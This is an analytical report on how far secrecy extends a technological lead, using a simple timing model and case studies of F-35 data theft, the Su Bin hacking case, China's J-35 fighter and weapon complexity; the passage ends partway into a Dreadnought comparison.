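# Can secrecy preserve a technological lead? The F-35, rocket designs and AI

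## What a technological lead is and how it leaks

A technological lead is the time between one country bringing a capability into regular service and a rival doing the same with an equivalent one. Test flights of a prototype do not count. Governments usually try to protect a lead with secrecy. They classify drawings, vet staff, isolate computer networks and forbid engineers to discuss their work. How much do these measures extend the lead?

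People have two conflicting intuitions about technological leads, and each is right about some technologies. One is that the plans are what matters, so a thief who copies them erases the lead almost at once. People often talk this way about the theft of design data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter. The other is that rivals catch up even if the plans stay secret, because physics is the same everywhere and a good engineer who knows that a machine works will eventually find out how. Which intuition is right for a given technology depends mostly on how long a rival needs to turn a complete set of plans into a working product.

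### Plans, skill and the capacity to use them

If a bakery starts selling a new kind of loaf in March and the shop across the street sells one as good in September, the bakery's lead is six months. The recipe is design information, meaning anything that people can write down and copy, and an employee could photograph it in a second. In a weapons programme, design information includes the drawings, specifications, source code and test data.

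The rival baker could not learn from the photograph how to tell by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. That is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. The sociologist Harry Collins followed an unusually clear case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000). For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die out extremely slowly. Physicists express this as a quality factor, and the team measured values of up to 400 million. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but none got much past 50 million. In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured more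 than 100 million.

The Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread, to do trial runs in a rougher vacuum (which halved the pumping time), and to keep making tiny changes for days after the readings seemed to have settled. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was only schematic. Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, because Western physicists also half-doubted the Russian result and wondered whether the Russian crystals were special.

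Twenty years is an extreme figure. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but whose machines kept destroying themselves. The technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Their documents did not mention gloves, so they had to discover the need for them by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. Tacit knowledge can therefore delay a competent rival for weeks or decades, and it is hard to predict which. Its owners can lose it too. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would to some extent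 have to reinvent the bomb, whatever the archives held.

The rival baker also needs an oven, staff and some experience of baking bread. Absorptive capacity is the equivalent for technology, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled people and experience that someone needs in order to use another's design. The term comes from the study of firms. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Similarly, students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. Firms acquire absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, so a latecomer cannot simply buy it when the stolen plans arrive, and a firm that neglects a field early on may shut itself out for good.

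*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) extends the idea from firms to countries. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of the requirements for nuclear weapons, none of which a spy can deliver in a briefcase: fissile material, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage large-scale construction.

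### The channels

Design information, and sometimes the skill that goes with it, reaches rivals by five routes.

- People: engineers change employers or countries, students go home from foreign laboratories, and insiders sell or give away what they know.
- Intrusion into networks: hackers copy files from the leader's computers or from those of its suppliers.
- Captured or purchased hardware: the rival takes an example apart and measures it to work out how to make one, which is reverse engineering.
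- Open publication: papers, patents, manuals and conference talks put the information where anyone can read it.
- Authorised transfer: the leader sells, licenses or gives the technology away, often with training included.

Network intruders get files, while people and licensed transfers can also bring skill. Japanese and South Korean firms caught up after the 1950s partly through "know-how" contracts that gave them blueprints, access to manufacturing and exchanges of staff. Cheung and colleagues credit those contracts with teaching the firms to reverse engineer. After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to states such as Libya or North Korea, but Carrigan reports that this exodus never happened. States that made progress towards a bomb relied almost entirely on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories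 and then gone home.

A 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, used citations to measure how long ideas take to spread between firms, and found lags of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The longer lags are consistent with the idea that using information takes longer than getting it, since Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, whereas a citation shows that somebody has built on it. Both studies cover civilian business, where people generally don't face prison for disclosing information, so they provide little evidence about how long a classified programme stays secret.

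### A simple model

The model below is this report's own simplification, meant only to separate delays that people tend to confuse. All times are measured from the date the leader fields the technology.

- T_leak is the time until the rival has the design.
- T_build is the time the rival then needs to field an equivalent.
- T_own is the time the rival would need with no leak at all.

The rival can copy or work alone, and it fields an equivalent by whichever route finishes first. So

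lead = the smaller of T_own and (T_leak + T_build).

If the design leaks on the day of fielding, T_leak is zero and the lead is T_build, the time the rival needs to copy it. If it never leaks, the lead is T_own, the time the rival needs working alone. Compared with an immediate leak, perfect secrecy can therefore extend the lead by at most T_own minus T_build, which is zero when copying would take the rival as long as working alone.

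| | Fighter aircraft | Copied file |
|---|---|---|
| T_own | 15 years | 6 months |
| T_build | 12 years | 1 month |
| T_leak | 1 year | 0 |
| Lead | 13 years | 1 month |
| Lead if the design never leaks | 15 years | 6 months |
| Most that secrecy can add to an immediate leak | 3 years | 5 months |

With the fighter, the leader would keep twelve of its fifteen years even if it published the drawings, because the rival would still have to build the factories, train the people and test the aircraft. Some scholars argue that T_build has grown as weapons have become more complex. Secrecy adds the other three years, which is a lot in a war but only a fifth of the possible lead. With the file, secrecy accounts for five months out of six, so lessons about technology theft from one example would be a poor guide to the other.

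T_leak is negative when the theft comes before fielding. If spies take the fighter's drawings five years before it enters service, the lead falls to seven years. Perfect secrecy would have added eight years, well above the three-year ceiling, which holds only for leaks on or after the fielding date. Secrecy therefore adds the most to the lead during development. However, drawings stolen that early are unfinished, and the rival may spend years on a layout that the leader has since dropped, so T_build would probably be longer than twelve years, which would offset some of the loss.

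In 1985 the CIA, working from classified Soviet documents, judged that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects already well advanced and by up to five years for projects at an early stage. These figures are upper limits based on an intelligence agency's judgement of an opponent, and they cover research but not production. On these estimates, theft could save the Soviet Union a few years, but it still had to do the rest of the work itself.

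The model treats a leak as a single delivery of everything, though real thefts are partial. It also treats T_own as independent of what the leader does. This is wrong in one important respect, because fielding a technology shows everyone that it can work, and no classification system can hide that once the product is in use. Collins quotes a physicist on building helium-neon lasers, which takes so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing that the laser can work: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

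The model alone also doesn't show who is ahead on a given day, because the leader may keep improving. Suppose the leader in the fighter example fields a better version every six years. The rival completes its copy of the first version in year 13, when the third has already been in service for a year. As long as both sides keep their pace, the rival can copy every version and never catch up. If the leader stops after the first version, its advantage is gone in year 13. Continued improvement protects the leader less in the file example. If the leader produces a new version every three months and the rival copies each one a month later, the rival has the latest version two months out of every three.

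Secrecy differs from denial, which means keeping goods or services from a rival whether or not it knows how they work. The bakery practises secrecy when it locks up its recipe, and denial when it persuades the town's only oven-maker not to sell to the shop across the street. In the model, secrecy postpones T_leak, while denial lengthens T_build and often T_own. Export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners, can serve either purpose. If a rival has the plans but cannot get the machine tools, its delay is evidence for the value of denial, not of secrecy.

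### What secrecy costs its owner

Secrecy slows the people who work under it. The United States protects its most sensitive projects with special access programmes, which admit only named individuals, and one of them covers most information about the B-21 bomber. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that when planners lack access, secret weapons appear even in classified war games as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", and players must take it on trust that the weapons exist and will work. The few officials who can see everything are senior and busy, so hardly anyone has time to think about how the secret programmes fit together.

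Secrecy also limits outside checking. Cohen and Levinthal observed that a group that shares one specialised language can stop taking in outside knowledge, the "not invented here" problem. They were writing about ordinary firms, but a secret programme imposes that isolation by rule. James Holmes of the Naval War College adds in *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) that crews who never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly, and that it might not work at all.

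Secrecy can also undermine deterrence, because a weapon that the rival has never heard of cannot frighten it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines clandestine capabilities, which depend on secrecy to be effective. A method of breaking into the enemy's software, for example, may stop working the same week the enemy learns about it, while a tank would still work. The owner of a clandestine capability must therefore choose between keeping a secret that deters nobody and revealing it, which invites a repair. Most earlier scholars assumed that states would hide these capabilities. The paper argues that revealing them can be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition, depending on whether the owner has other means of doing the same job and how readily the rival could respond. An owner would conceal a unique capability that the rival could easily counter, but could safely reveal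 one of many that exploits a weakness the rival would need years to repair.

Peacetime matters because in a major war the owner will use what it has. In a crisis, the rival may back down, fix the weakness it has just seen and reopen the dispute two years later, as Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast interview.

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track the submarines but kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to find a remedy fairly easily. A spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker gave the secret away. On Long's account, the Soviets then built missiles of much longer range and kept the submarines near home, where their own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of its tracking ability,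 and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American industrial strength was a "mountain" too high to climb. Holmes gives weight to an old Soviet preference for defence, which longer-range missiles finally allowed the navy to follow, so the Walker ring may explain less of the Soviet retreat than Long's account suggests.

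Either way, the Soviets moved out of reach of the American tracking system rather than copying it. Evading a system is quicker than copying it, and the model above does not include evasion. A leak can remove most of the leader's advantage long before any rival fields an equivalent.

The owner of a technology can sometimes reveal what it does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details of how. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. However, much of what is known about the deception comes from the account of a man who helped run it. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken suggests that partial disclosure can also provoke a competitor into spending money on defences against something it only half understands.

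Any display of a technology also risks making the rival want it too. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, discusses this risk. In the model, a demonstration can shorten T_own without changing T_leak, even if every drawing stays secret. News that a helium-neon laser could run shortened T_own for everyone who later tried to build one.

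## The theft of F-35 design data and the Chinese fighters that followed

The theft of F-35 data is the best-known recent case of stolen design information. Enough is public about the theft and the fighter that followed to add rough dates to the model of a lead.

The F-35 is a single-seat, single-engine stealth fighter whose shape and materials return only a weak radar echo. Lockheed Martin builds three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B, which can land vertically, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. More than a thousand companies supply parts. Eight countries besides the United States (Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway) helped pay for its development, and firms in those countries make some of the parts. Each supplier needs some of the technical data, so an intruder who fails to break into Lockheed Martin's systems can try a smaller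 firm with weaker security.

### What the intruders took

The Wall Street Journal first made the theft public in April 2009, and Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* summarised its report the same day. Intruders had entered the networks of two or three contractors, in 2007 or earlier, and copied a large amount of data about the system that diagnoses faults during flight. They did not reach the data on flight controls and sensors, which was stored on computers with no internet connection. Their software encrypted the files as it sent them out, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what the intruders had taken. Dorothy Denning of the Naval Postgraduate School doubted that investigators would ever identify the intruders without China's cooperation, and pointed out that somebody else could have hijacked Chinese computers to make the theft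 appear to come from China.

The American government eventually knew more than this. In January 2015 Der Spiegel (2015) published slides that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. Archivists date the slides, catalogued as the NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015), to 2011. Under "radar design" the NSA listed the number and types of modules, the small transmitter-receivers that make up the radar's antenna. It also listed detailed engine schematics, methods for cooling gases, treatments for leading and trailing edges, and maps of how heat spreads over the aft deck, the surface near the exhaust.

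Some press reports overstated what the list contains. The Washington Free Beacon, for instance, reported that China had obtained digital design information on several types of radar module. The slide shows only that China obtained the number and types of modules, which would help it estimate the radar's range but would not help it much in making the modules.

Press accounts also disagree on how much data was stolen. Silicon Republic's *Snowden documents reveal China stole 50TB of fighter jet secrets* (2015) attributes all 50 terabytes to the F-35. Paganini (2015), in *Snowden reveals that China stole plans for a new F-35 aircraft fighter*, applies the figure first to the F-35 and later to everything stolen. Silicon UK's *Leaked NSA Documents Detail Chinese Theft Of US Fighter Plans* correctly treats it as the total. The figure is at the bottom of a slide covering everything the NSA grouped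 under the code name Byzantine Hades. The slide also lists the B-2 bomber, the F-22 fighter, the F-35, a space-based laser, submarine and missile designs, aerial refuelling schedules and the personnel records of 33,000 Air Force officers. For the F-35 alone, the NSA wrote only "many terabytes", as The Diplomat noted.

Hong Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the allegations "totally groundless and unproven" and told reporters that the complexity of such attacks makes their source extremely hard to identify. That is generally true, but the NSA had better evidence than an outsider would. According to the Free Beacon, other slides in the same release describe how the agency broke into a machine that Chinese military hackers were using.

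The stolen data may all have been unclassified. Several reports described the files as Top Secret, but that marking was on the slides. It protects what the NSA knew about the theft and does not show how sensitive the files were. The F-35 programme office told Reuters that the documents showed only unclassified data and that classified information "remains secure", The Washington Times (2015) reported. The office had an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement fits the 2009 account, in which the intruders could not reach the most sensitive material.

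It also fits what Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 19 June 2013. He was "reasonably confident" that the classified information was well protected but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information. In the official transcript, he adds that "part of that is being stolen right now". *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*, by David Alexander of Reuters, quotes him as saying "a lot of that" instead. Witnesses can usually correct a transcript before Congress prints it, so Alexander's version may be what Kendall said.

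A senator asked whether the thefts made the aircraft itself more vulnerable. Kendall thought the damage was instead that they reduced the cost and lead time for rivals designing their own aircraft, which he called a "substantial advantage" to give away. The theft of unclassified data can therefore do harm. But thousands of engineers at hundreds of firms need access to the working data, and classifying more of it would impose the burdens of a secret programme on all of them.

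### Su Bin's shopping list

The NSA slides are a summary, but the criminal case against Su Bin shows in detail how one theft worked, because he pleaded guilty and prosecutors filed evidence. Su, a Chinese citizen, owned a Beijing company that sold cable equipment to the aviation industry. He admitted to conspiring with two people in China to hack from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*. Canadian police arrested him in 2014, and in July 2016 an American judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

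Su could not break into networks himself. He told the hackers which people and companies to target, and one of them e-mailed him lists of the files that the hacker could reach. In January 2010 Su sent back a 1,467-page list, mostly about Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft, with 146 files and folders highlighted. He then translated some of what the hackers stole and showed C-17 files to experts in China. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), prosecutors argued that without Su the hackers would not have known whom to target, what to take or how to explain its value, which suggests that even effective theft requires some absorptive capacity.

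Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, took the hackers in the original complaint to be freelancers who picked targets to suit likely customers. By 2016 prosecutors described both men as Chinese military officers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* places them in the air force. The group's reports on its finds went to an intelligence department of the army's general staff. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the officers worked through front companies and Su hoped to sell the data, although he said he never earned anything from it.

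The case covers a small part of the total theft. According to AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), the e-mails mention 65 gigabytes over two years, just over a thousandth of the NSA's figure of 50 terabytes for the total. The Register (2014) reported that investigators believed 220 megabytes concerned the F-22. Most of the rest concerned the C-17, though counts of those files differ. The hackers claimed 85,000, according to the court filing, while Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations gives 630,000. The prosecutors could not establish which company had lost each file, because several firms often held the same data.

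The F-35 document in the case was a flight test plan. Su e-mailed a partly translated copy to one of the hackers on 3 May 2012. John Korstian, the Lockheed Martin engineer responsible for the original, told the court that it had taken 59,959 working hours to produce, or roughly thirty people for a year. The plan set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours each would fly, which instruments to fit, and which techniques would find the aircraft's limits. The stolen copy was evidently a later edition than Korstian's 2001 original. He noticed that it included pictures of a Boeing 737 that Lockheed Martin converted into a flying test bed for the F-35's electronics after 2001.

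A test plan would show a rival what the most experienced maker of stealth fighters thought worth measuring, and in what order, so the rival could skip some of its own planning. It would not explain how to build an F-35. Photographs of a presentation about an F-22 part, which were also stolen, were closer to a design. The part ejects missiles from a bay inside the fuselage. Stealth aircraft need such a part because missiles hung under the wings reflect radar. Nicolas DeSimini, who wrote the presentation, testified that a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the work.

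Su himself made larger claims in a 2011 e-mail quoted in Sandboxx's *The man who stole America’s stealth fighter secrets for China*. He promised that the F-22 and F-35 material would let China catch up rapidly and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". He was trying to sell the material, so his promise is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers could do with it.

### Eighteen years from theft to service

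Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, a state-owned manufacturer, first flew its FC-31 stealth fighter, also known as the J-31, on 31 October 2012, and flew it in public at the Zhuhai air show in November 2014. The Diplomat reported that the chairman of Shenyang's parent company boasted the FC-31 would "finish off" the F-35 in the sky, but that most aviation experts were sceptical. China's air force did not order the FC-31. It already had a larger stealth fighter, the J-20, coming from a rival manufacturer in Chengdu. Shenyang offered the FC-31 for export but found no buyer.

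The project survived because the navy needed a stealth fighter for its carriers. A longer and heavily revised prototype flew in December 2016, and a carrier version with folding wings, the J-35, flew in October 2021. The air force then took a land-based version, the J-35A, and showed it at Zhuhai in November 2024. Both versions flew over Beijing in the military parade of September 2025. That month the navy released film of a J-35 taking off by catapult from the *Fujian*, its newest carrier, which entered service in November. China did not announce when the fighter became operational. Aircraft with unit markings appeared during 2025, so that is the earliest reasonable year for entry into service. A strict standard, such as a full squadron ready for combat, would probably give a later year.

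China publishes no production figures, but serial numbers visible in photographs suggested that it had built tens of J-35s at most by the end of 2025. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35s in 2025 alone and had built more than 1,200 in total. The J-35's engines are a weak point. The first FC-31 flew on two Russian RD-93s, which are derived from the MiG-29's engine. Analysts believe that the production aircraft use the WS-21, a Chinese engine of the same class, and that Shenyang is waiting for the stronger WS-19.

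| | F-35 | FC-31 and J-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Contract, October 2001 | Earliest reported theft, 2007 |
| First flight | December 2006 | October 2012 |
| Entry into service | July 2015 (F-35B) | 2025 |
| Carrier version in service | February 2019 | 2025 |
| Starting point to service | 14 years | 18 years |
| First flight to service | 8½ years | 13 years |

China took about four years longer to get from the first stolen files to a fighter in service than Lockheed Martin took to get from a contract to one. Even counting from May 2012, when Su sent the test plan, China took thirteen years, until 2025. In the model, T_leak is minus eight years, because the theft came eight years before the F-35 entered service. T_build is eighteen years, so the lead is ten years. For the carrier versions alone, the lead is six or seven years.

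Part of the eighteen years was a wait for a customer, so China could have had the aircraft sooner if its government had been in a hurry. But the lead is longer than ten years if the J-35 is not yet equivalent to the F-35, which nobody outside China can measure.

The F-35 is also a lenient standard of comparison, because the programme was badly run. The Pentagon began production before the first test flight, a decision that Kendall had called "acquisition malpractice", and then paid to rebuild finished aircraft whenever a test revealed a fault. The services had originally planned to have the fighter from 2010. One might have expected a thief who could see the leader's mistakes to beat this schedule comfortably. But the disorder also made the stolen data less valuable, because files taken in 2007 described a design that engineers were still changing in 2013.

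No one can observe T_own, the time Shenyang would have needed without any theft. As a rough guide, the CIA estimated in 1985 that stolen technology could save the Soviet Union at most five years of research. If that limit also applied to China, and if each year saved in research shortened the whole program by a year, the American lead without the theft would have been between ten and fifteen years. In that case, better secrecy would have lengthened the lead by at most half.

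### Is the J-35 a copy?

The claim that the FC-31 is based on stolen F-35 data rests mainly on how similar the two aircraft look. AIN argues that the FC-31's layout drew on the data that Su supplied, partly because Shenyang had previously built little except versions of Russian Sukhoi fighters. Su's F-35 document, a test plan, is an unlikely source because he sent it less than six months before the FC-31 first flew, when the prototype must have been nearly complete. The earlier intrusions are more likely sources, since the five years between 2007 and the first flight were long enough for stolen data to shape the layout.

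The two aircraft look alike from the front. Both have two outward-leaning tail fins, air intakes beside the cockpit with a smooth bump in place of the usual gap, wings and tailplanes with parallel edges, and weapons bays inside the fuselage. Most of these features follow from the physics of radar, which detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. The echo is strongest from a surface that faces the radar squarely or from two surfaces that meet at a right angle, so designers lean the tail fins to avoid a right angle with the tailplane. They also line up the edges of wings, tails and doors in a few shared directions, which concentrates the reflections into a few narrow beams that usually miss a given radar. Carrying missiles inside the fuselage also reduces the echo.

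None of this was an American secret by 2007. Some of the mathematics came from a method for calculating reflections from edges that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in Moscow in 1962. Lockheed's engineers read an American translation in the 1970s and used it to design their first stealth aircraft. Aviation magazines printed photographs of American stealth fighters. South Korea's KF-21, which first flew in 2022, has a similar outline, but Lockheed Martin gave the Koreans some licensed help, so it is imperfect evidence that designers arrive at this shape independently.

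The bump in the intake is a better test, because Lockheed developed it and physics does not require it. It keeps slow-moving air out of the engine, replacing a heavier device that does the same job. Chinese engineers had already put one on a prototype of the JF-17, a cheap export fighter, which flew in 2006, before the earliest reported F-35 intrusion. They could therefore copy or rework the idea from published material.

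The differences are also large. The F-35 has one engine, and its fuselage is short and wide partly because the design had to leave room for the vertical-landing version's lift fan. The FC-31 had two engines, no vertical-landing version, and a fuselage about 17 metres long, compared with 15.7 metres for the F-35A. Shenyang also had to fit folding wings and strengthen the aircraft for catapult launches, and F-35A drawings would not have helped much with either. If Shenyang had traced the F-35, it would probably have reproduced the aircraft's dimensions or arbitrary design choices, and no public evidence shows that it did.

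The theft probably helped. Chinese organisations spent years on it and would hardly have continued if their engineers had found the results useless. Kendall, who knew more than he could say in an open hearing, said it saved China time and money, but did not say that China had copied the aircraft. The stolen data plausibly let Shenyang drop bad options early and check its calculations against a known answer.

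### What a drawing can and cannot carry

A competent aircraft company can learn an aircraft's shape from good drawings, including the angles of its edges, the curve of the intake duct, the arrangement of a weapons bay, and where to route cooling air around the exhaust. Stolen test plans and results show which problems appeared and when. Shenyang could use all of this with its existing factories.

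The engine is the clearest case in which stolen designs were not enough to reproduce the technology. The NSA listed "detailed engine schematics" among the thefts, yet Shenyang's FC-31 flew in 2012 with two Russian RD-93 engines, which together produce under 40,000 pounds of thrust. The F-35's single engine, Pratt & Whitney's F135, produces about 43,000 pounds.

The reason is largely in the turbine. Its blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, run cooling channels through it and coat it with ceramic. A schematic shows where the channels go, but not the furnace settings, alloy purity or inspection routine that together determine whether most blades come out sound or are scrapped. Manufacturers learn these by casting a great many blades. The Glasgow physicists met the same kind of obstacle with their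 sapphire, but making a blade involves many such steps, and the Chinese engineers had no week-long visit from a Pratt & Whitney expert.

Radar-absorbing coatings are similar. A rival can learn the ingredients from a file or a stolen sample, but it must still apply the coating at the right thickness across the whole aircraft, including around every door and fastener, and its ground crews must be able to repair the coating in salt air on a ship's deck.

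The F-35's sensor software combines readings from the radar, cameras and radio receivers into one picture for the pilot. In principle it is the easiest part of the aircraft to copy, because the source code is a file. No public evidence shows that anyone stole it, and the 2009 report listed sensor data among the material the intruders could not reach. A thief who got the code would still have to reproduce the American sensors it was written for or rewrite much of the program.

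The 2013 Senate hearing showed that the Americans were still struggling with the F-35 even though they had every drawing. Seven years after the first flight, contract deadlines had slipped, and pilots could not yet fly the plane in bad weather or within 25 miles of lightning. The tail hook needed more tests. Kendall described the pilot's helmet, which displays the sensor picture, as on the edge of acceptable. He told the senators that the software was largely a matter of time and money. Lockheed Martin also had the people who had produced the design and tens of billions of dollars, and it still needed another two years to deliver a version that the Marines would accept.

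### Exposure by choice

The United States also deliberately sells the F-35 to other countries. About twenty have bought or ordered it, including Japan, Israel, South Korea and Poland. Kendall told the senators that the partners' purchases cut the price of each aircraft, and the programme's director put the reduction at almost 20 per cent. The allies also get an aircraft that works with American forces. In exchange, the United States accepts that more people will see, touch and repair it.

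The United States does not give foreign buyers everything, and it has withheld the F-35's source code even from Britain, its closest partner. An insider or a spy at a foreign air base could get hardware, maintenance manuals, coating samples, and measurements of how the aircraft looks on radar. The Navy takes the hardware risk seriously. When an F-35C fell off the carrier *Carl Vinson* into the South China Sea in January 2022, the Navy spent more than a month arranging to lift the wreck from a depth of about 3,800 metres.

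Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that measurements of an aircraft can matter more than its manuals. Turkey had joined the programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft, and made about 900 of the parts. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and the White House removed it from the programme within days of the first delivery in July 2019. American officials feared that the S-400's radar, operating near Turkish F-35s and with Russian technicians present, would record how the fighter appeared on radar from many angles and distances. Russia could then improve its radars against the F-35 without building a stealth fighter of its own. The Soviet Union had responded to American submarine tracking in a similar way.

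Turkey's removal from the F-35 program meant that it lost the aircraft and the manufacturing work, and the Pentagon estimated that finding other suppliers would cost over $500 million. Congress then barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey as long as Turkey kept the S-400. President Trump talked in 2025 of letting Turkey back in, but the S-400 remained the obstacle.

Selling F-35s to the Gulf states raises the same worry about China. The United Arab Emirates agreed in January 2021 to buy 50 of the aircraft, but suspended the talks that December after American officials demanded safeguards, partly because its mobile network used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Saudi Arabia has asked for as many as 48. In November 2025 Trump announced that he would approve a sale, days after the New York Times reported a Pentagon intelligence assessment that China could acquire the aircraft's technology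 through Saudi Arabia, by espionage or through the two countries' security partnership.

Supporters of the sale answered that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from someone else, possibly China, which is offering the J-35A for export. This argument has some merit, because a country that flies Chinese fighters gives China money, data and influence. The intelligence warning is sound, but the J-35's history suggests that access to Saudi aircraft would save China more time in learning to detect the F-35 than in building engines and software.

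Israel objected for another reason. It is the only country in the Middle East that flies the F-35, and American law requires the government to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. American officials told reporters that the Saudi version would lack some features of the Israeli one. After Trump's announcement, the two governments still had to negotiate a contract, and the administration had to notify Congress, which could stop the sale only by passing a resolution with enough votes to override a veto.

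## Dreadnought and the J-20: whether complexity slows copying

Shenyang took eighteen years to get from the first stolen F-35 files to a fighter in service. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that any country copying a leading modern weapon should expect a long wait. Shenyang's delay may therefore not have been just bad luck, though the company had no customer for part of that time. The Gillis' main case is the J-20, the larger stealth fighter from Chengdu, which they compare with the American F-22.

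They were arguing against an old idea, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". He argued that a latecomer gets the leader's research free, avoids its mistakes and can spend the savings on improvements. Many scholars of international relations assumed that this holds for weapons, and some thought that hacking and global trade had strengthened it. The brothers asked why anyone would then pay to innovate, when waiting and copying would be cheaper. They also noted that Google and Microsoft had struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets, despite having plenty of money and engineers.

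### How weapons became harder to copy

A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, one of the 1950s had tens of thousands, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. Parts can interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts can form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts can form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never come near each other, but engineers have to find the ones that interfere. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli gives the example of a flawless component that may resist corrosion poorly because of an electrochemical mismatch with the part beside it.

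The parts also have to be more exact. On a stealth aircraft, three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin can spoil its protection from radar. Software has also taken over much of the flying. The F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Engineers can't work out a program by measuring a captured computer, as they could the curve of a captured wing.

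Gilli and Gilli think that copying saves time only if the rival can cheaply acquire the absorptive capacity to use a foreign design and the leader's know-how spreads. They argue that both conditions held around 1900 but neither does now.

A century ago, factories could switch easily from civilian to military work. Firms that made bicycles and sewing machines had most of the tools and skills needed to make cars, and in the First World War Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering that business. In the 1930s Germany started with no significant aircraft industry and built one of the world's leading ones in three years. Today an arms maker needs supersonic wind tunnels, radars that work at several frequencies, and test pilots with combat experience, and no car company has these. Naval shipyard workers take six to eight years to approach full productivity,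 and the most demanding jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience.

The Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviets could not use it because their milling machines did not cut metal accurately enough. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold them suitable machines in breach of Western export controls. Even after the secret was out, the West could hinder copying by withholding the machines.

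The other half of the brothers' argument is that tacit knowledge has grown along with the number of choices a designer faces. A drawing records what the designers chose but seldom why. The brothers quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

No single person holds this knowledge either. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, believed that the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft to enter service, would never fly because its shape was so inefficient. The shape was inefficient, but the aircraft flew because software continually corrected its course, and dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing that software. A rival who had questioned Johnson about stealth would have heard that it was hopeless. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more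 than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

In the model of a lead, copying (T_build) therefore now takes a rival nearly as long as working alone (T_own), so secrecy can add little to the lead.

### Germany after 1906 and China after 2005

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines and a main armament of only big guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's.

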